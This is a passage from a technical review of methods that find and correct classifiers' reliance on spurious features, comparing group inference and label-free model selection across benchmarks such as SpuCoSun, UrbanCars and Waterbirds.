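Joshi and colleagues built the SpuCoSun dataset to vary how quickly a network learns the spurious feature while changing little else. The task is to classify scenes as recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure. Each scene also contains an object made by an image generator. In 98.5% of a class's training images, the object comes from the category paired with that class (sports equipment for recreational scenes, fruit and vegetables for residential, baked goods for cultural and containers for infrastructure). Each of the other three categories appears in 0.5% of the class's images, so the four classes and four categories form 16 groups.

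In the fast version, every category has one kind of object, so sports equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version, every category has three kinds, so sports equipment can be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball. The images are otherwise identical. The variety raises what Yang and colleagues call the noise-to-signal ratio of the spurious feature, and the network did learn the feature later.

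The table gives worst-group test accuracy and, after it, the difference from group balancing.

| Method | Slow version | Difference | Fast version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 29.3% | −40.6 | 21.9% | −42.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 55.8% | −14.1 | 63.5% | −0.9 |
| SPARE | 62.2% | −7.7 | 66.3% | +1.9 |
| EIIL | 65.9% | −4.0 | 64.4% | 0.0 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 65.5% | −4.4 | 64.7% | +0.3 |
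| Group balancing, true groups | 69.9% | – | 64.4% | – |

On the fast version, inferring the groups works almost as well as knowing them, but Just Train Twice and SPARE fall well behind on the slow version. Joshi and colleagues explain that when the network needs longer to learn the object, it already relies partly on the scene at the early checkpoint, so these methods mistake some minority images for majority images. The methods did assign a larger share of the minority to the majority on the slow version, which supports this explanation.

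EIIL is an exception. Its accuracy doesn't fall on the slow version, and it trails group balancing there only because group balancing scores 5.5 points higher than on the other version. EIIL retrains with group DRO, so group DRO with the true groups is arguably a fairer reference, and EIIL matches it on both versions. Group balancing's gain also accounts for 5.5 of the 13.2 points by which Just Train Twice's deficit grows. That gain is somewhat uncertain, because the benchmark lists exactly the same averages for group balancing on a different dataset (69.9% for the worst group and 79.1% overall), which may be a coincidence or a copying error. But the drops in accuracy of 7.7 points for Just Train Twice and 4.1 points for SPARE don't depend on the group balancing results.

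### Learning both features at once

Qiu and colleagues tested group inference on data where the core and spurious features are closer in difficulty. One dataset uses their Boolean staircase functions, with a core feature of 14 values, a spurious feature of 10 values, a 90% majority and 60,000 examples. The other uses Domino images, which join two pictures into one. In the usual easy version, the spurious half shows a handwritten digit. In the hard version, the core half shows a cat or a dog, the spurious half shows a truck or a car, and the halves agree in 95% of images.

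After every epoch, they paused training and ran several methods, including Just Train Twice and SPARE. They compared the flagged set $A$ with the true minority $B$ using the *Jaccard score*,

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 1 if the sets are identical and falls both when a method misses minority examples and when it flags majority ones. Flagging the whole dataset gives a score equal to the minority's share, here 0.10 or 0.05. On the hard staircase and hard Domino data, the highest score at any epoch stayed below 0.5. The methods did better on data with an early phase in which the network used almost nothing but the spurious feature.

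The score can drop this far even when the network has learned only a little of the core feature. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with a 90% majority, a network that uses only the spurious feature misclassifies exactly the 1,000 minority examples, so the score is 1. Suppose the network has instead learned enough of the core feature to get 30% of the minority right, but gets 5% of the majority wrong because it has learned both features imperfectly. The error set then contains 700 minority and 450 majority examples, and the score is $700/1{,}450 = 0.48$. With half of the minority right and 10% of the majority wrong, the score is 0.26.

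Retraining can still work when the score is below 0.5. The error set that Liu and colleagues obtained on Waterbirds would score only about 0.31 against the two minority groups, but retraining with it still raised worst-group accuracy considerably because its many waterbirds offset the class imbalance. The staircase and Domino data have no such imbalance, so the wrongly flagged examples don't provide this benefit.

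They may even do harm. In one small staircase, for example, the label is the sign of $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. The label equals $x_1$ for three quarters of the inputs, so a network that has learned only this first term misclassifies the other quarter. In these errors, $x_1$ is always the opposite of the label, so upweighting them is like giving most of the weight in an image dataset to cats that look like dogs. If the errors get ten times the weight of other examples, $x_1$ agrees with the label in only 23% of the reweighted data, and the second network starts by learning that the label is $-x_1$.

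This would explain why retraining did so badly. The table shows average accuracy with the majority and minority groups weighted equally, calculated from the correlations that Qiu and colleagues report.

| Training | Hard staircase | Hard Domino |
|---|---|---|
| On data without the spurious correlation | 88% | 85% |
| Standard training | 78% | 69% |
| Four methods without group annotations | 35% to 64% | 39% to 58% |
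| Standard training, last layer retrained on balanced data | 81% | 78% |

With the best inferred groups from any epoch, worst-group accuracy after retraining was 42% on the staircase data, which is worse than guessing, and 53% on the Domino data. Standard training must have reached a worst-group accuracy of at least 56% on the staircase data, because the two groups averaged 78% and neither can exceed 100%. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data helped, but balancing the data requires the group annotations that group inference is supposed to replace.

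Qiu and colleagues also found low scores on real datasets such as MultiNLI and CivilComments. They add that a word like "not" can be both a spurious feature and part of a sentence's meaning, so the two may not be separable in these datasets.

### Does a slower feature do less harm?

The failures arguably matter little, because a spurious feature that the network learns no sooner than the core feature should do little damage. The theories of Yang and colleagues and of Fazla and Hashemi support this, as does an experiment by Nam and colleagues in which colour was the core feature and the digit the spurious one. Qiu and colleagues paired trucks and cars with spurious pictures of increasing difficulty (the digits 0 and 1, then 7 and 9, then dresses and coats) and found that the harder pictures reduced final performance less.

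On slow SpuCoSun, however, standard training still reached only 29.3% on its worst group. The slower feature did somewhat less harm than the fast one, which gave 21.9%, but both results are more than 40 points below group balancing. They do not refute the argument, because Joshi and colleagues designed both versions so that the network learns the object before the scene, but they do show that it offers limited reassurance. A feature can be slow enough to mislead Just Train Twice and SPARE and still fast enough to do nearly all of its harm. Hard Domino seems to be a similar case, since the spurious half lowered average accuracy from 85% to 69% although trucks and cars are not trivial to tell apart.

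### Two spurious features in UrbanCars

In UrbanCars, the background and an object beside the car are both spurious features. Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy drops, compared with data like the training set, when one or both features point to the wrong class. The table shows these drops in percentage points and the epoch at which each method inferred its groups. The SPARE row comes from Yang and colleagues.

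| Method | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Just Train Twice, epoch 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, epoch 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, epoch 1 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, epoch 2 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| SPARE, epoch 2 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.9 |
| Group DRO, true background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
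| Group DRO, true object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of true labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Just Train Twice and EIIL reduce a network's reliance on one spurious feature but increase its reliance on another, and shifting the measurement by a single epoch changes which is which. Li and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole dilemma and attribute it to the order in which the network learns the features. They tested a standard network on validation images where neither the background nor the object predicts the label. After one epoch, 82.6% of its answers matched the background, 60.6% the object and 55.2% the car itself. After two epochs, the background and the object each matched about 71%.

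At epoch 1, the network's errors are therefore mostly images with a misleading background. Because the two spurious features are independent, the object still matches the label in 95% of those images. Giving those images extra weight makes the background less useful and leaves the object as useful as before. The result at epoch 2 is harder to explain, because the network then used both features about equally, yet the methods mainly corrected its reliance on the object.

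The group DRO rows show that inferring one feature perfectly doesn't solve the problem. With true background labels, group DRO performs almost exactly as EIIL does at epoch 1. EIIL evidently found the background groups well, but it found only those.

Alavi (November 2026) offers a mechanism he calls loss of accidental support. In a linear model, each feature adds its strength to the output if it matches the label and subtracts it otherwise. An image is classified correctly if the total is positive. For example, the strengths might be 2 for the car, 4 for the background and 3 for the object.

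| Image | Network uses both spurious features | Network no longer uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both match | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Only background misleads | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Only object misleads | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both mislead | 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

When only the object misleads, the network relied on the background to get the right answer. Without the background it fails, even though the worst total has risen from −5 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a spurious feature never lowers worst-group accuracy but can lower accuracy on other groups.

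The prediction was tested by training networks on edited images from a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second spurious feature. Removing the networks' reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. The theory covers edited images, not reweighted ones, but reweighting produced the same pattern on UrbanCars. There, group DRO with background labels made the accuracy drop larger when only the object was misleading and smaller when both the object and the background were.

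The same dilemma appears on ImageNet, where watermarks, texture and background are all spurious features. EIIL reduced the accuracy drop on images with altered texture from 69.4 to 66.0 points, but increased the drop caused by a watermark from 25.4 to 33.5 points.

### How far SPARE answers the problem

SPARE is the only method in the UrbanCars table that reduces all three drops without group annotations for the training data. It comes close to a method by Li and colleagues that left drops of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points but requires the types of spurious feature to be known in advance. Yang and colleagues attribute the result to more accurate groups. In the example, the error set would contain only the images in which both features mislead, but clustering could also separate the images with one misleading feature, because their outputs of 1 and 3 are far from the majority's 9.

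The size of SPARE's advantage is uncertain. Yang and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 76.9% for SPARE, 55.8% for Just Train Twice and 50.6% for EIIL. They say they subtracted the largest drop in accuracy from the accuracy on data like the training set. That calculation matches the figures for the other methods, but for SPARE it gives 96.6 − 8.9 = 87.7%. The 76.9% may be the lowest accuracy over all eight groups, which is a stricter measure than the one used for the other methods. In addition, the figures for the other methods come from Li and colleagues' runs.

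Joshi and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the SPARE paper, reran the methods with more careful tuning on annotated validation data. Worst-group accuracy was 80.5% for SPARE, 78.9% for EIIL, 68.3% for Just Train Twice and 56.8% for standard training, compared with 82.7% for group balancing. SPARE's lead over EIIL shrank from 26.3 points to 1.6, which is less than the variation between runs.

Better tuning may raise worst-group accuracy without removing the trade-off between the two features. In Alavi's experiments, Just Train Twice reached 71.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 20.0% for his standard network. It closed the gap for misleading backgrounds, but the drop for misleading objects grew to 16.4 points.

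### More groups and more classes

Joshi and colleagues also compared datasets with different numbers of groups and classes. One of them, SpuCoAnimals, has four classes of ImageNet photographs. Landbirds mostly appear against land, waterbirds against water, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. The table shows the gap between average and worst-group test accuracy in percentage points, calculated from their results. The first gap is the mean for Just Train Twice, SPARE and EIIL, and the second is for three methods that use the true groups.

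| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Gap with inferred groups | Gap with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 14.9 | 10.6 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| SpuCoSun (slow) | 4 | 16 | 20.4 | 10.7 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with the number of groups. With the true groups, it is larger for eight groups than for four but hardly larger for sixteen, so part of the difficulty does not come from inferring the groups. They suggest it is hard to find settings that suit many minority groups at once. Group DRO also gave very different weights to minority groups of the same class and size, which may lead it to overfit one of them.

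The extra accuracy lost by inferring the groups follows the number of classes more closely. It is at most 4.3 points on the datasets with two classes and more than 9 on those with four, though Just Train Twice accounts for much of this. Joshi and colleagues also found that with four classes, methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower average accuracy, whereas on UrbanCars the two were almost unrelated. Their explanation is that harder classification tasks need minority examples that represent their class well, which upweighting outliers doesn't provide. As they acknowledge, these comparisons are loose because the datasets differ in many other ways.

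### Harder tests since 2025

For his most difficult dataset, Alavi added four spurious features to 8,000 small pictures of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each feature matched the label 95% of the time. Standard training reached 99.2% accuracy on similar data but 0.0% on the worst of the 16 feature combinations, where Just Train Twice reached 0.2%. Group DRO with the true groups reached 34.4%, although about 73% is possible using the animal alone. Better group inference could not have closed this gap, because all four features disagree with the label in only about one image in 160,000, so the training set probably contained no such image to upweight.

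On Spawrious, a dataset in which location is the spurious feature, Just Train Twice did no better than standard training. When each class had its own typical location, worst-group accuracy was 53.7% with Just Train Twice and 55.1% with standard training. In a version with several classes and locations linked to one another, the figures were 26.6% and 34.1%. Group DRO reached 80.1% on the first version and 40.2% on the second. The training settings may be partly responsible for Just Train Twice's low accuracy, because it also reached only 49.8% on CelebA in these experiments, far below the roughly 80% that other researchers have measured.

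*Let Samples Speak* (2025) proposes a signal meant to work even when the spurious feature isn't simple. It relies on the observation that examples affected by a spurious feature tend to be more scattered in the network's internal features. Its method improved worst-group accuracy by more than 20% over standard training on image and text benchmarks. Just Train Twice, which uses early errors, has also beaten standard training by a wide margin on some benchmarks, so this gain does not yet show that the new signal works where early errors fail.

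Signals from a converged network can miss spurious features too. Alavi found that when cat and dog pictures contained eight of them, randomising one at a time rarely changed the predicted class, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found none of them in three of five runs, while one that measured the change in the network's output found all eight. Kumar's blur test also counts changed predictions, but it alters the whole image at once, so it may not have the same weakness.

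## Choosing when to measure without group labels

On UrbanCars, moving the measurement by one epoch changed which spurious feature Just Train Twice and EIIL corrected. Most papers choose that epoch using group annotations, even for methods that they describe as working without them. The training set has no annotations, but the researchers run the method with many settings and keep the run with the highest worst-group accuracy on an annotated validation set. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, point out that EIIL, Just Train Twice and two methods that retrain only the last layer all depend on this step. Yang and colleagues, in their comparison of methods, mark PGI and Learning from Failure as depending on it too.

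### What the annotations contribute

Liu and colleagues varied the first stage of Just Train Twice from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was high only between 40 and 60 epochs, and the error sets were less informative outside that range. On the other three datasets they tried only one and two epochs, and they attribute this to the small size of Waterbirds. Dataset size explains most of the difference, since 60 epochs of Waterbirds amount to about 288,000 images and one epoch of CelebA to about 163,000.

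They also tested choosing the settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group annotations. The table gives worst-group test accuracy under each rule.

| Method | Waterbirds: chosen by worst group | Waterbirds: chosen by average | CelebA: chosen by worst group | CelebA: chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
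| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Without the annotations, all three methods score below standard training (72.6% and 47.2%), although Liu and colleagues tuned standard training on the annotated data too. The worst group has little effect on average accuracy. If the validation data had the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, a gain of 24 points on waterbirds on land would raise the average by 0.3 points, and a loss of 0.4 points on landbirds on land would cancel it. Choosing by average accuracy also tended to favour longer training and weaker penalties on large weights, both of which make memorisation easier.

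The annotated set can be small. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but only 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth (993 images) was enough for 82.2%. The Waterbirds result is optimistic because the validation set shows each class equally often on both backgrounds. The 119 images include about 13 waterbirds on land, whereas a random sample with the training proportions would include one or two. CelebA is a more realistic test. Its 993 images probably include eight or nine blond men, so a single photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than 10 points. Choosing settings with so few examples may have worked because there were few settings to choose between.

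### How early is early?

SPARE reduces the problem by searching a much smaller range of epochs. Yang and colleagues' theory predicts that the groups separate near the start of training, so they search only the first two epochs on the benchmarks. The theory doesn't determine which epoch to use, because its time limit contains an unknown constant.

One way to choose between the two epochs is to cluster the validation images at each, compare the clusters with the true groups, and keep the epoch whose lowest recall over the groups is highest. Other methods require training a final model for every candidate to compare worst-group accuracy. Scoring the inferred groups directly avoids that training, and in the benchmark by Joshi and colleagues, tuning this way took about a hundredth of the computation. It still requires group annotations, because recall is calculated from the true groups.

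Yang and colleagues chose the epoch for Restricted ImageNet without using annotated groups. They looked at the clusters after epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8, and at epoch 8 one of the two insect clusters visibly consisted of insects on green leaves. This method requires a person to recognise the spurious feature in a set of pictures, which would be harder with a feature such as a faint colour cast. In an appendix, however, they say that they picked the epoch by the final model's average accuracy on the test set. That also needs no group labels, but the test set should not have been used to make the choice. They add that SPARE was not sensitive to the choice of epoch on this dataset.

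Epoch 8 on Restricted ImageNet is later than the epochs chosen on the benchmarks, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. Their networks for Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars were pretrained on ImageNet, while the one for Restricted ImageNet started from random weights. A pretrained network probably has features that respond to water or foliage before training starts and only has to connect them to the labels, whereas a network with random weights has to learn such features first. The difference is much larger in training images processed than in epochs, with about 2.1 million for Restricted ImageNet and fewer than 10,000 for Waterbirds.

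Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, though. LeNet-5, apparently trained from random weights, separated the groups in Colored MNIST by epoch 2, or about 100,000 images. Colour is given directly by the pixel values, whereas a network has to learn to detect leaves. The delay may therefore depend on how much the network still has to learn before it can detect the spurious feature. No experiment here isolates this effect, because the datasets and learning rates also differ.

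There is no standard epoch at which to measure, even for the same dataset and pretrained network. On Waterbirds, SPARE measures at epoch 2 and Just Train Twice at epoch 60, partly because SPARE's learning rate is ten times as high. A developer who copies either number without the other settings could easily measure at the wrong time.

### Comparing classes instead of groups

Li, Liu and Hu propose a rule for Bias Amplification that uses only class labels. They compute the validation accuracy of each class and average the differences over all pairs of the $C$ classes,

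$$\text{ClassDiff} = \frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big|\text{Acc}_i - \text{Acc}_j\big|,$$

then keep the settings and the stopping point with the lowest value. They prove that if no two groups differ in accuracy by more than $\epsilon$, ClassDiff is at most $\epsilon$. So a low ClassDiff is necessary for similar group accuracies, but it isn't sufficient. If the network gets 99% of each majority group right and 60% of each minority group, and the groups have the same proportions in both classes, ClassDiff is zero. It is also close to zero for a network that guesses at random between two classes.

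The table gives worst-group test accuracy with annotated validation data and then with ClassDiff, all from runs by Li, Liu and Hu.

| Dataset | Bias Amplification | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.2% → 89.1% | 86.8% → 87.1% |
| CelebA | 83.5% → 80.1% | 78.7% → 75.4% |
| MultiNLI | 71.2% → 70.8% | 68.1% → 66.5% |
| CivilComments | 79.3% → 79.3% | 77.7% → 77.7% |

These losses are small, even though the rule can easily fail in theory. The rule works when the spurious feature harms one class more than the others, as it does on these benchmarks. The worst groups, waterbirds on land in Waterbirds and blond men in CelebA, each belong to the rarer class in their dataset. Li, Liu and Hu also varied the sizes of classes and groups in controlled datasets, and found that lower ClassDiff went with higher worst-group accuracy in all of them. They make an exception for runs in which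 ClassDiff only fluctuates around one value.

The rule is better at rejecting bad models than at ranking good ones. In Kumar's experiment with blurred images, the two classes differed by 13.3 points on the test set after standard training, by 2.3 points after retraining with the blur-based groups and by 4.4 points after retraining with the true groups. Choosing the model with the smallest difference would correctly rule out standard training, but it would also select the model retrained with the blur-based groups over the one retrained with the true groups, which had 5 points higher worst-group accuracy.

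The rule again looks better on Waterbirds than it would on ordinary data. In the evenly split Waterbirds validation set, a 30-point drop in accuracy on waterbirds on land lowers accuracy on the whole waterbird class by 15 points. With a random split, the same drop would lower class accuracy by only 1.5 points. On CelebA, where the validation set has nearly the same group proportions as the training set, both methods scored more than 3 points lower with the rule.

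Another option is to use auxiliary vectors, as Bias Amplification does, to make the stopping point matter less. The developer has to choose the strength of these vectors well. At a strength of 5, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds still fell from 83.5% to 77.4% when the first stage lasted 100 epochs instead of 80.

### Letting a biased model define the groups

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, score candidate models on groups defined by a second, biased model. To build the biased model, they first train a network by *self-supervised learning*, which needs no labels. The network learns, for instance, to give two altered copies of the same picture similar internal features. They then freeze the network and train a single linear layer on top to predict the class. This layer is too simple to fit every training image, and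 they expect it to rely on the spurious feature.

Each validation example now has a true label $y$ and a biased prediction $b$. With $K$ classes, there are $K^2$ combinations. If $S_{y,b}$ is the set of validation examples with a given combination, the score of a candidate model $f$ is

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,b}\text{Acc}(f; S_{y,b}).$$

For tasks with few classes, such as Waterbirds and CelebA, they use the lowest of these accuracies instead of the average. Waterbirds that the biased model classifies as landbirds then serve as a proxy for waterbirds on land. With two classes, this splits each class into the examples the biased model gets right and those it gets wrong. This applies the idea of Just Train Twice to held-out data, where the model can't eliminate its errors by memorising the examples.

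uLA uses the same biased predictions to train its final model. Suppose 90% of the images that the biased model classifies as waterbirds are waterbirds. During training, at the default strength, uLA adds $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ to the final model's log-odds for "waterbird" on these images. The final model therefore gains little from learning the background again. uLA removes this adjustment at test time.

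The approach assumes that the biased model's mistakes follow the spurious feature. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the resulting score on CIFAR10 with image corruption as the spurious feature. Across many settings, the score had a correlation of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89) with the average of the true groups' test accuracies. The correlation was 0.69 (0.59 to 0.77) when the biased model came from ordinary supervised training, so the intervals overlap slightly. Ordinary supervised training can fit the training set completely, in which case the score approaches ordinary average accuracy.

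Without annotated validation data, worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, though the CelebA figure varied by 3.7 points between runs. The best method in the comparison that used annotated validation data reached 90.5% and 88.1%. The differences of 4.4 and 1.6 points are only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by giving up the annotations, because the two methods also train differently. Just Train Twice, with annotated validation data, reached 86.0% and 81.1% in the same comparison.

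Tsirigotis and colleagues still had to choose how long to train the biased classifier, and on Waterbirds they considered lengths from 50 to 5,000 steps. They chose the length by the same score, even though changing the biased classifier changes the groups on which the score depends. They report that freezing a self-supervised network makes the result less sensitive to this length, but on Waterbirds they used a network pretrained on ImageNet instead, to match earlier work.

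Tsirigotis and colleagues also describe a case in which annotations can't help with the choice. The task is to recognise the shape of coloured objects in photographs of a robot arm holding them. Each of the six shapes appears in only three of six colours in both the training and the validation data. The missing combinations appear only in the test set, so validation scores can't measure accuracy on them. Accuracy averaged over all combinations was 47.7% for standard training, 46.0% for group DRO and 80.5% for uLA. They attribute uLA's gain to self-supervised pretraining, not to better groups.

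### Validation sets from inferred environments

Like XRM and Kumar's blur test, EVaLS doesn't need an early checkpoint. Ghaznavi and colleagues start from a fully trained network, freeze everything except its last layer and split the validation set at random into two parts. From the first part, they take the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss in each class, and retrain the last layer on them. The high-loss examples should contain more of the minority and the low-loss examples more of the majority. The right $k$ depends on how much the two groups overlap, so it has to be chosen by validation.

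Ghaznavi and colleagues use the second part to choose $k$ and the other settings without group labels. They split it into two environments with EIIL's search, then split each environment by class label. They keep the settings whose lowest accuracy across the resulting sets is highest. The environments only need to contain different shares of the minority, a difference they call the *group shift*, and don't have to match the true groups.

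For example, suppose a minority makes up 5% of a class overall, but 30% of it in one environment and 1% in the other. Model A gets 98% of the majority and 60% of the minority right, and model B gets 92% and 88%. A has the higher average accuracy, at 96.1% to B's 91.8%. In the environment with more minority examples, A scores 86.6% and B 90.8%, so comparing the models on their worse environment correctly selects B. If the minority shares were 5.5% and 4.5% instead, A would score higher in both environments.

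On the datasets with a spurious correlation, the average group shift was 28.7 points, about the same as in this example. It was only 0.8 points for toxic comments in CivilComments, and 1.1 and 1.9 points for two of the classes in MultiNLI. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore don't apply the label-free version to these two datasets. They argue that the attributes are less predictive of the label in these datasets, so the network's outputs contain little information about the attributes.

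Where the method applies, choosing the settings without group labels gives nearly the same worst-group accuracy as choosing them with true groups: 88.4% versus 89.4% on Waterbirds, 85.3% versus 84.6% on CelebA, and 82.1% versus 83.5% on UrbanCars. All three differences are within the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, the balanced validation images help again, because the last layer trains on them.

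Annotations can be a disadvantage if they cover the wrong feature. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two spurious features, the style and the colour of a small picture, and annotated only the style. EVaLS did better without the annotations than when it used them to choose settings. Both versions did better than a method that also balanced its training data by style. A validation score based on style alone need not penalise a model that relies on colour.

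### Comparisons from 2026

In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compare methods at several levels of annotation. Without group annotations, they choose the settings with the highest worst-class accuracy. Like ClassDiff, this rule assumes that the worst group lowers the accuracy of its whole class, but unlike ClassDiff, it doesn't reward a model for being equally bad on every class.

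The paper's method, MARLA, starts from a trained network and gives more weight to held-out examples when the network assigns their correct label a low probability. It finds the few directions in the network's internal features along which these weighted examples vary most, then trains a correction to the outputs that uses only those directions. The table gives worst-group accuracy for MARLA and some of the paper's baselines.

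| Method | Validation groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.5% | 60.2% | 48.2% | 62.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| EVaLS | No | 80.7% | 58.3% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| MARLA | No | 90.1% | 82.8% | 69.7% | 71.6% |
| CVaR DRO | Yes | 75.5% | 62.2% | 63.0% | 68.7% |
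| Just Train Twice | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| GIC | Yes | 86.3% | 89.4% | – | 72.5% |
| MARLA | Yes | 90.7% | 85.0% | 69.6% | 72.9% |

MARLA loses at most 2.2 points without the annotations. It comes close to the best results in the table on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but on CelebA it is 6.6 points behind GIC, which uses annotated validation data.

The large drop for Just Train Twice may partly reflect the fact that its two rows come from different teams. The row without annotations is a rerun, while the other repeats the original figures of Liu and colleagues. Gourabathina and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they ran both versions on two medical datasets. On GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart disease, worst-group accuracy was 67.2% without annotations and 90.2% with them. On MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records, the annotations made almost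 no difference (72.1% without and 71.9% with). Standard training reached 93.3% on GRACE and 72.1% on MIMIC-IV, so the annotations reduced the harm Just Train Twice did on GRACE but did not make it better than standard training on either dataset.

EVaLS also scores far below the results reported by Ghaznavi and colleagues, by 7.7 points on Waterbirds and 27.0 on CelebA. The selection rule may be one reason. If Gourabathina and colleagues chose the settings for EVaLS by class accuracy, as they describe for this comparison, they replaced the inferred environments that EVaLS relies on. The low scores on MultiNLI and CivilComments are less surprising, since Ghaznavi and colleagues had excluded both datasets.

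Gourabathina and colleagues also tested validation data annotated for only one of the attributes covered by the evaluation. On GRACE, annotating only the patients' age raised Just Train Twice from 67.2% to 86.4%, and annotating only their sex raised it to 90.2%, as high as with full annotation. On CivilComments, MARLA scored between 65.2% and 66.8% with one annotated identity, lower than with none. But standard training scored 48.0% in that test and 63.2% in the others, so the results are probably not comparable.

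## Telling reliance on a spurious feature from other causes of a gap

Group inference methods, and the selection rules that work without annotations, mostly treat high loss or wrong answers as a sign of a spurious feature. But a network also does badly on examples that are rare, wrongly labelled, hard to recognise or from a small class. Upweighting such examples may still produce a better model, but a developer has to rule out these other causes before saying what the network relies on.

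### How other causes look during training

| Cause | Loss during training | Resemblance to a spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Small class | High at first, because the network begins by predicting the larger classes | Errors pile up in one class and go to another |
| Rare kind of example | Falls late, because few examples push the weights in its favour | Minority groups are usually rare too |
| Wrong label | Can rise at first, then falls when the network memorises the example | Minority loss can rise and fall in the same way |
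| Example hard to recognise | Falls slowly | The example stays in the error set for a long time |
| Groups with different variance | Curves can cross once or twice | A gap opens and reverses even without a spurious feature |

Class size can have a strong effect. The Restricted ImageNet training set, for example, contains 147,873 dogs but only 6,500 cats and 3,900 frogs. Yang and colleagues briefly trained a network on it for EIIL, and the network classified about 96% of the dogs correctly but only 3% of the cats and frogs. EIIL then put 92% of the cats and 88% of the frogs in the part of the data that contained only errors, compared with 2% of the dogs. A spurious feature is unlikely to explain errors on nearly all of a class. Waterbirds on water dominate Just Train Twice's error set for a similar reason. Comparing examples within a class removes most of this effect.

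The other causes can operate within a class. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, created them one at a time. For rarity, they built 20 classes from a set of small photographs, each with five subclasses containing 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. The network took longer to permanently learn images from smaller subclasses. For difficulty, they mixed handwritten digits with photographs and mislabelled a tenth of each. Many correctly labelled photographs took as long to learn as the mislabelled examples. Learning time therefore measures how hard an example is for the network, but cannot be used on its own to identify why.

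For their own measure, they train a network on half of the data until it fits every example, then continue on the other half and record when it forgets each example from the first half. The network forgets mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly, and it mostly retains complex ones. According to their theory, it forgets mislabelled examples faster than rare ones because the second half contains many similar examples with the correct label, which pull the prediction away from the wrong label. Few examples in the second half resemble a rare example, so its prediction changes more slowly.

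When 10% of the photographs were mislabelled, early forgetting ranked a mislabelled example above a correctly labelled one 94% of the time, compared with 74% for late learning. The network's total confidence during the first round did just as well (95%), so the second round isn't always necessary.

Early forgetting does not distinguish wrong labels from spurious features, though. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from planes, the first images it forgot included horses against blue backgrounds and planes against green ones. This is probably because the second half contains many planes against the sky, and training on them makes the network more likely to classify a horse against the sky as a plane. Someone has to look at the forgotten images to tell a wrong label from a misleading background. Deleting them automatically to clean a dataset could remove the minority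 and strengthen the spurious correlation. The measure also depends on the learning rate in the second round, since the network may forget nothing if the rate is very low and almost everything if it is very high.

### Matching loss curves to known cases

An example's whole history contains more information than the moment at which the network learns it. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) records the model's average confidence in each example's correct label and how much that confidence varies between epochs. An example with confidences of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 has the same average as one that stays at 0.5, but its confidence varies much more. *infoVerse* (2023) lists many such measures, including one that takes the difference between the output for the correct class and the highest output for any other class, and adds it up over all epochs. This sum differs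 between easy, hard and mislabelled examples.

Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata Archaeology*, compare the full loss curve with the curves of examples whose type is known, which they call probes. They make most probes automatically, for instance by replacing labels at random or adding noise to images. Typical and atypical probes come from an existing score of how well networks predict an example that they haven't trained on. The network trains on 250 probes of each type along with the rest of the data. For any other example, the method finds the $k = 20$ probes with the closest loss curves and estimates the probability of type $m$ as

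$$p(m \mid s_i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(s_i)} \mathbb{1}[m_j = m],$$

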